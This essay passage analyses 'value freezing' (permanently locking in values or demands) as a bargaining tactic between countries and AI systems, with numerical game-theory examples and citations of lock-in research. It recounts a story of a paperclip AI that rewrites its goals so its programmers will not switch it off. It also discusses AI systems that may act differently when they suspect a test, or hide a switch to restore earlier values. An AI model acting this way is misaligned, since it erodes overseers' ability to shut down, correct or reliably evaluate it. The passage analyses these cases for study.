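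Both countries care about the order of magnitude of what they get, so going from 1 unit to 10 matters to them as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On this scale, 10,000 units count as 4 and 1 unit counts as 0. An even chance of either counts as 2, the same as getting 100 units for certain. An even split would give each country 5,000 units, fifty times as many. Forethought argues that the countries should make a deal early, because its expected benefit shrinks as it becomes clearer who would win.

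This also means either country would accept anything over 100 units to avoid the race. If one froze a demand for 9,000 and the other believed it, the other should take the remaining 1,000. A country could therefore gain much more by moving first than in the 100-unit game.

But the country making the demand also wants to avoid the race. On its own scale, 9,000 units count as about 3.95 and 5,000 as about 3.70, so it would gain 0.25 if the demand succeeded. If the demand failed and the two countries raced, it would lose 1.70. It should freeze the demand only if it is at least 87% sure that the other will give way. Even if it demanded nearly everything, it would need to be about 85% sure.

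A country that valued every unit equally would take much bigger risks in bargaining. The race would be worth just over 5,000 units to it, about the same as an even split, so it would lose nothing if it froze a demand for 9,000 and the demand failed. Finnveden and colleagues point out that agents with such values also have an unusually strong reason to make the future stable, because most resources are in space and would be usable for a very long time. The agents with the least to lose from strategic freezing may therefore be the most likely to freeze their values even without a bargaining motive.

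Another drawback of moving first is that both sides can try it, as the two AGIs with different definitions of bullying do in *The Commitment Races problem*.

### Protection against persuasion

A rival might also use AI to change what a person or a government wants. Freezing a value would prevent this, whether or not the rival knew about the freeze. Fear of manipulation is therefore a separate motive from the strategist's and the zealot's. The strategist needs her rival to know that her value is frozen, and the zealot would freeze his even if nobody were trying to change his mind.

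MacAskill mentions highly persuasive new ideologies among the things that could upset the balance of power during an intelligence explosion, so the fear is reasonable. But freezing protects whatever someone believes at the time, including anything a manipulator has already persuaded them of. One commenter on *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, a post about keeping moral reflection separate from the struggle for power, worried about people who adopt bad ideas and then ask their AIs to lock those ideas in. The commenter thought this problem was very large, "easily >50%". Another participant guessed 10% for failures of deliberation that wise people could avoid and a further 10% for harder ones. They thought the avoidable failures would mainly come from the ability to lock in a suboptimal view.

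These are guesses, and they differ greatly. Someone who fears manipulation has to weigh the chance of being manipulated against the chance of learning something true. If a wrong change of mind would do as much harm as a right one would do good, freezing helps only when manipulation is the more likely cause of later changes. An adviser that screens out manipulative messages would be better protection than freezing, if one could trust the adviser.

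### Merging aims with an ally

The case for freezing is stronger when the frozen value works as a promise. In Miller and colleagues' opening story, programmers worry about what their paperclip machine will do once it is more powerful and may switch it off. The machine responds by giving their wishes as much weight as paperclips. Later it divides its utility function equally between paperclips, the programmers and humanity in general, so by the time it can turn everyone into paperclips, its utility function no longer favors doing so.

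Two machines can reassure each other in the same way. Suppose a paperclip machine and a thumbtack machine can each make 40 of their favourite item alone. If they work together, they can make 50 of each. But either could cheat, getting 70 of its own item and leaving the other with 10. Under their original values, both would cheat, so neither trusts the other and they work alone.

Now each machine gives 40% of its weight to the other's item. Cooperating is worth 50 to the paperclip machine. Cheating would produce 70 paperclips and 10 thumbtacks, worth 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 10 = 46, so the machine prefers to cooperate, and it gains 10 paperclips by its original values. Any weight above a third would have been enough.

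If the thumbtack machine doesn't believe the change is real, it refuses to cooperate. The paperclip machine then works alone and still makes 40 paperclips, because it continues to prefer them to thumbtacks. So it loses nothing by being doubted, whereas a side that froze a demand for 60 lost everything when its rival doubted the commitment. Merging aims can therefore be worth trying even when the chance of being believed is far below 80%.

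The other machine may only be pretending to have merged. If so, it cheats and leaves the paperclip machine with 10. Cooperating is better than working alone only if the paperclip machine is more than 75% sure that its partner's change is real. Each machine therefore needs good evidence about the other, even though it loses little if its own evidence doesn't convince the other.

Merging also does less damage to the original values as a whole. The paperclip machine cares less about paperclips, but the thumbtack machine now cares about them too. Miller and colleagues call this conservation of preferences. When a side instead freezes a demand for 60, nobody else adopts the values it gives up.

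Finnveden and colleagues suggest that countries could use a similar method, building AI systems that hold and enforce a compromise between the countries' goals. A commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* goes further and proposes that the United States and China agree to produce a single "consensus" superintelligence aligned to what is good. They would first have to agree on what is good, and if they made their answer permanent, any mistake in it would be permanent too.

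An ally depends on the new value for as long as the alliance lasts. The programmers in the story most need the machine to care about them once it is too powerful for them to switch off. A sincere ally therefore has a better reason than a hard bargainer to make the change permanent.

### What freezing would give up

An early freeze is dangerous because people may not yet understand what they are bargaining over. Forethought cites the example of Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little.

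People who made similar mistakes about the resources of other star systems might never recover. Forethought suggests limiting the share of their future resources that people can trade away early, for example to 10%. The parties could also agree to cancel a deal if a future AI model judges that the deal was unwise given what they could have known at the time. A contract can include such a clause, but someone who has frozen a value cannot cancel it, even if freezing it proves unwise.

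The loss may extend to people who took no part in the bargain. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the most likely way for humanity to achieve a very good future is for some people to develop roughly the right moral views, or some motivation to promote what is good overall, and then trade or compromise with everyone else. The paper adds that an early lock-in event could prevent this. A power that had frozen its demands could be unable to learn that they were wrong or to accept a reasonable compromise.

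A threat may also fail, and the threatener may then carry it out. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that if nobody prevents such threats, the future could lose much of its value or even become worse than nothing. A side considering whether to freeze its values strategically has some reason to weigh this loss, since it would suffer too, but no selfish reason to weigh what bystanders would lose.

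### If defence is easy

Freezing is less rewarding if each side can keep what it already has. MacAskill thinks advanced technology might make defence much easier than attack, especially between star systems. Suppose each side in the 100-unit game can safely hold 45 units without an agreement. A flexible rival would then reject a demand for 60, because accepting would leave it with only 40.

A frozen demand for 54 could still beat an even split. If the rival is certain to be flexible and there is a 95% chance of being believed, the demand is worth 54 × 0.95 + 45 × 0.05 = 53.55, a gain of 3.55. Under the same conditions, a demand for 60 gained 7 when the sides had nothing to fall back on. Easy defence cuts the gain by about half, but failure now leaves the side with 45 instead of nothing, so it needs only about a 56% chance of being believed to break even, instead of 83%. It might still freeze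 its demand unless it valued later correction at more than 3.55.

Easy defence could also make people bargain harder over the first division of star systems. MacAskill points out that this division could last indefinitely if nobody can take a star system from its owner. Rivals would then have a strong reason to freeze their demands before the division, but little reason to do so afterwards.

### When a cheaper commitment is good enough

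Rivals with advanced AI could often use a treaty, a delegate or a surrogate goal instead of changing their own values. Forethought also describes a country that builds its promises into AI systems that could damage it if it broke them. Two countries could build a joint military force controlled by AI systems that enforce their agreement. They could also divide only the resources they expect to use in the next 20 years and negotiate again later. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 similarly allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent would be.

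With these substitutes, one country may still be unable to verify what the other's system would do, as Forethought acknowledges. A short-term agreement can also encourage both countries to compete for a stronger position before the next negotiation.

A substitute for freezing a value can be better even if rivals are less likely to believe it. Suppose an outside device that refuses anything under 60 has a 90% chance of being believed, compared with 95% for a frozen value, and the rival is again 95% likely to be flexible. The device is worth 51.3, which is 2.85 less than the frozen value. The side should still choose the device if being able to change its mind later is worth more than 2.85. If the two are equally believable, it has no strategic reason to choose the frozen value.

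One problem with temporary arrangements, according to MacAskill, is that a group that is secure for 10 years can use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. Finnveden and colleagues add that once a society has achieved the first stages of stability, extending it may take little extra effort. A lock that a government adopts as a bargaining tactic could therefore become permanent if the people who control it come to believe in what it protects.

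### Telling a strategist from a believer

People who want to discourage strategic freezing first need to recognise it. Someone who freezes a value to gain bargaining power and someone who sincerely believes in it may both announce that they will make it permanent, but they will probably react differently when their circumstances change.

| Before the freeze | Strategist | Believer |
|---|---|---|
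| Rivals could never find out about it | Loses interest | Freezes the value |
| All rivals disappear | Loses interest | Freezes the value |
| An outside lock would get the same terms | Uses the lock | Freezes the value |
| A different value would get better terms | Adopts the different value | Keeps the present one |
| The chance of being believed falls to 80% | Stays flexible | Freezes the value |
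| The freeze could end after the deal | Prefers this | Refuses |

Someone who fears manipulation would freeze her values even in secret, as a believer would, but might lose interest if all her rivals disappeared, as a strategist would. Asking about both situations therefore distinguishes all three motives, if people answer honestly.

A strategist will falsely claim to be a believer, because if her rival learns that she would accept an outside lock, he can ask her to use one that he knows how to break. Her earlier conduct is therefore better evidence than her answers. It is suspicious if she showed no interest in permanence until a rival appeared, chose an aversion to giving in rather than something she had always cared about, or spent more effort on proving the change than on deciding whether the value was right.

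With an AI system, investigators could test the motive for freezing a value by experiment. Finnveden and colleagues suggest testing a system's loyalty by putting copies of it in many simulated situations. Investigators could similarly give each copy the chance to freeze a value and tell only half of them that rivals would be able to see the freeze. If 90% of the copies that were told this froze the value and only 10% of the others did, the motive would be mostly strategic. If 90% of both groups froze it, the motive would be conviction or fear of manipulation.

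If a system suspected that it was being tested, it might freeze the value every time. Finnveden and colleagues think that testers at least as capable as the system could design situations in which it couldn't tell whether it was being tested. That may be realistic for a developer who controls the system, but much less so for a rival, who would need a copy of the system and would have to trust that it was the right one.

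These tests work only before the freeze. Once a strategist has really frozen a loathing of low offers, she no longer wants to lose it, and she gives the same answers as someone who froze it from conviction. She would keep it even if nobody could see it, and she would refuse to exchange it for an outside lock. Copies of an AI system in her position would behave like believers in the experiment. Old records might still show why the system made the change, but they describe what it used to want. Unless the system hid a switch that will restore its earlier values, its rivals face the same difficulty as they would with a fanatic.

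An offer of a substitute can therefore help only before the freeze. At that point a rival could persuade a strategist to accept a treaty or an outside lock, because she cares only about the terms. Afterwards, she may see that the loathing has served its purpose and is now losing her money, but she can no longer give it up.
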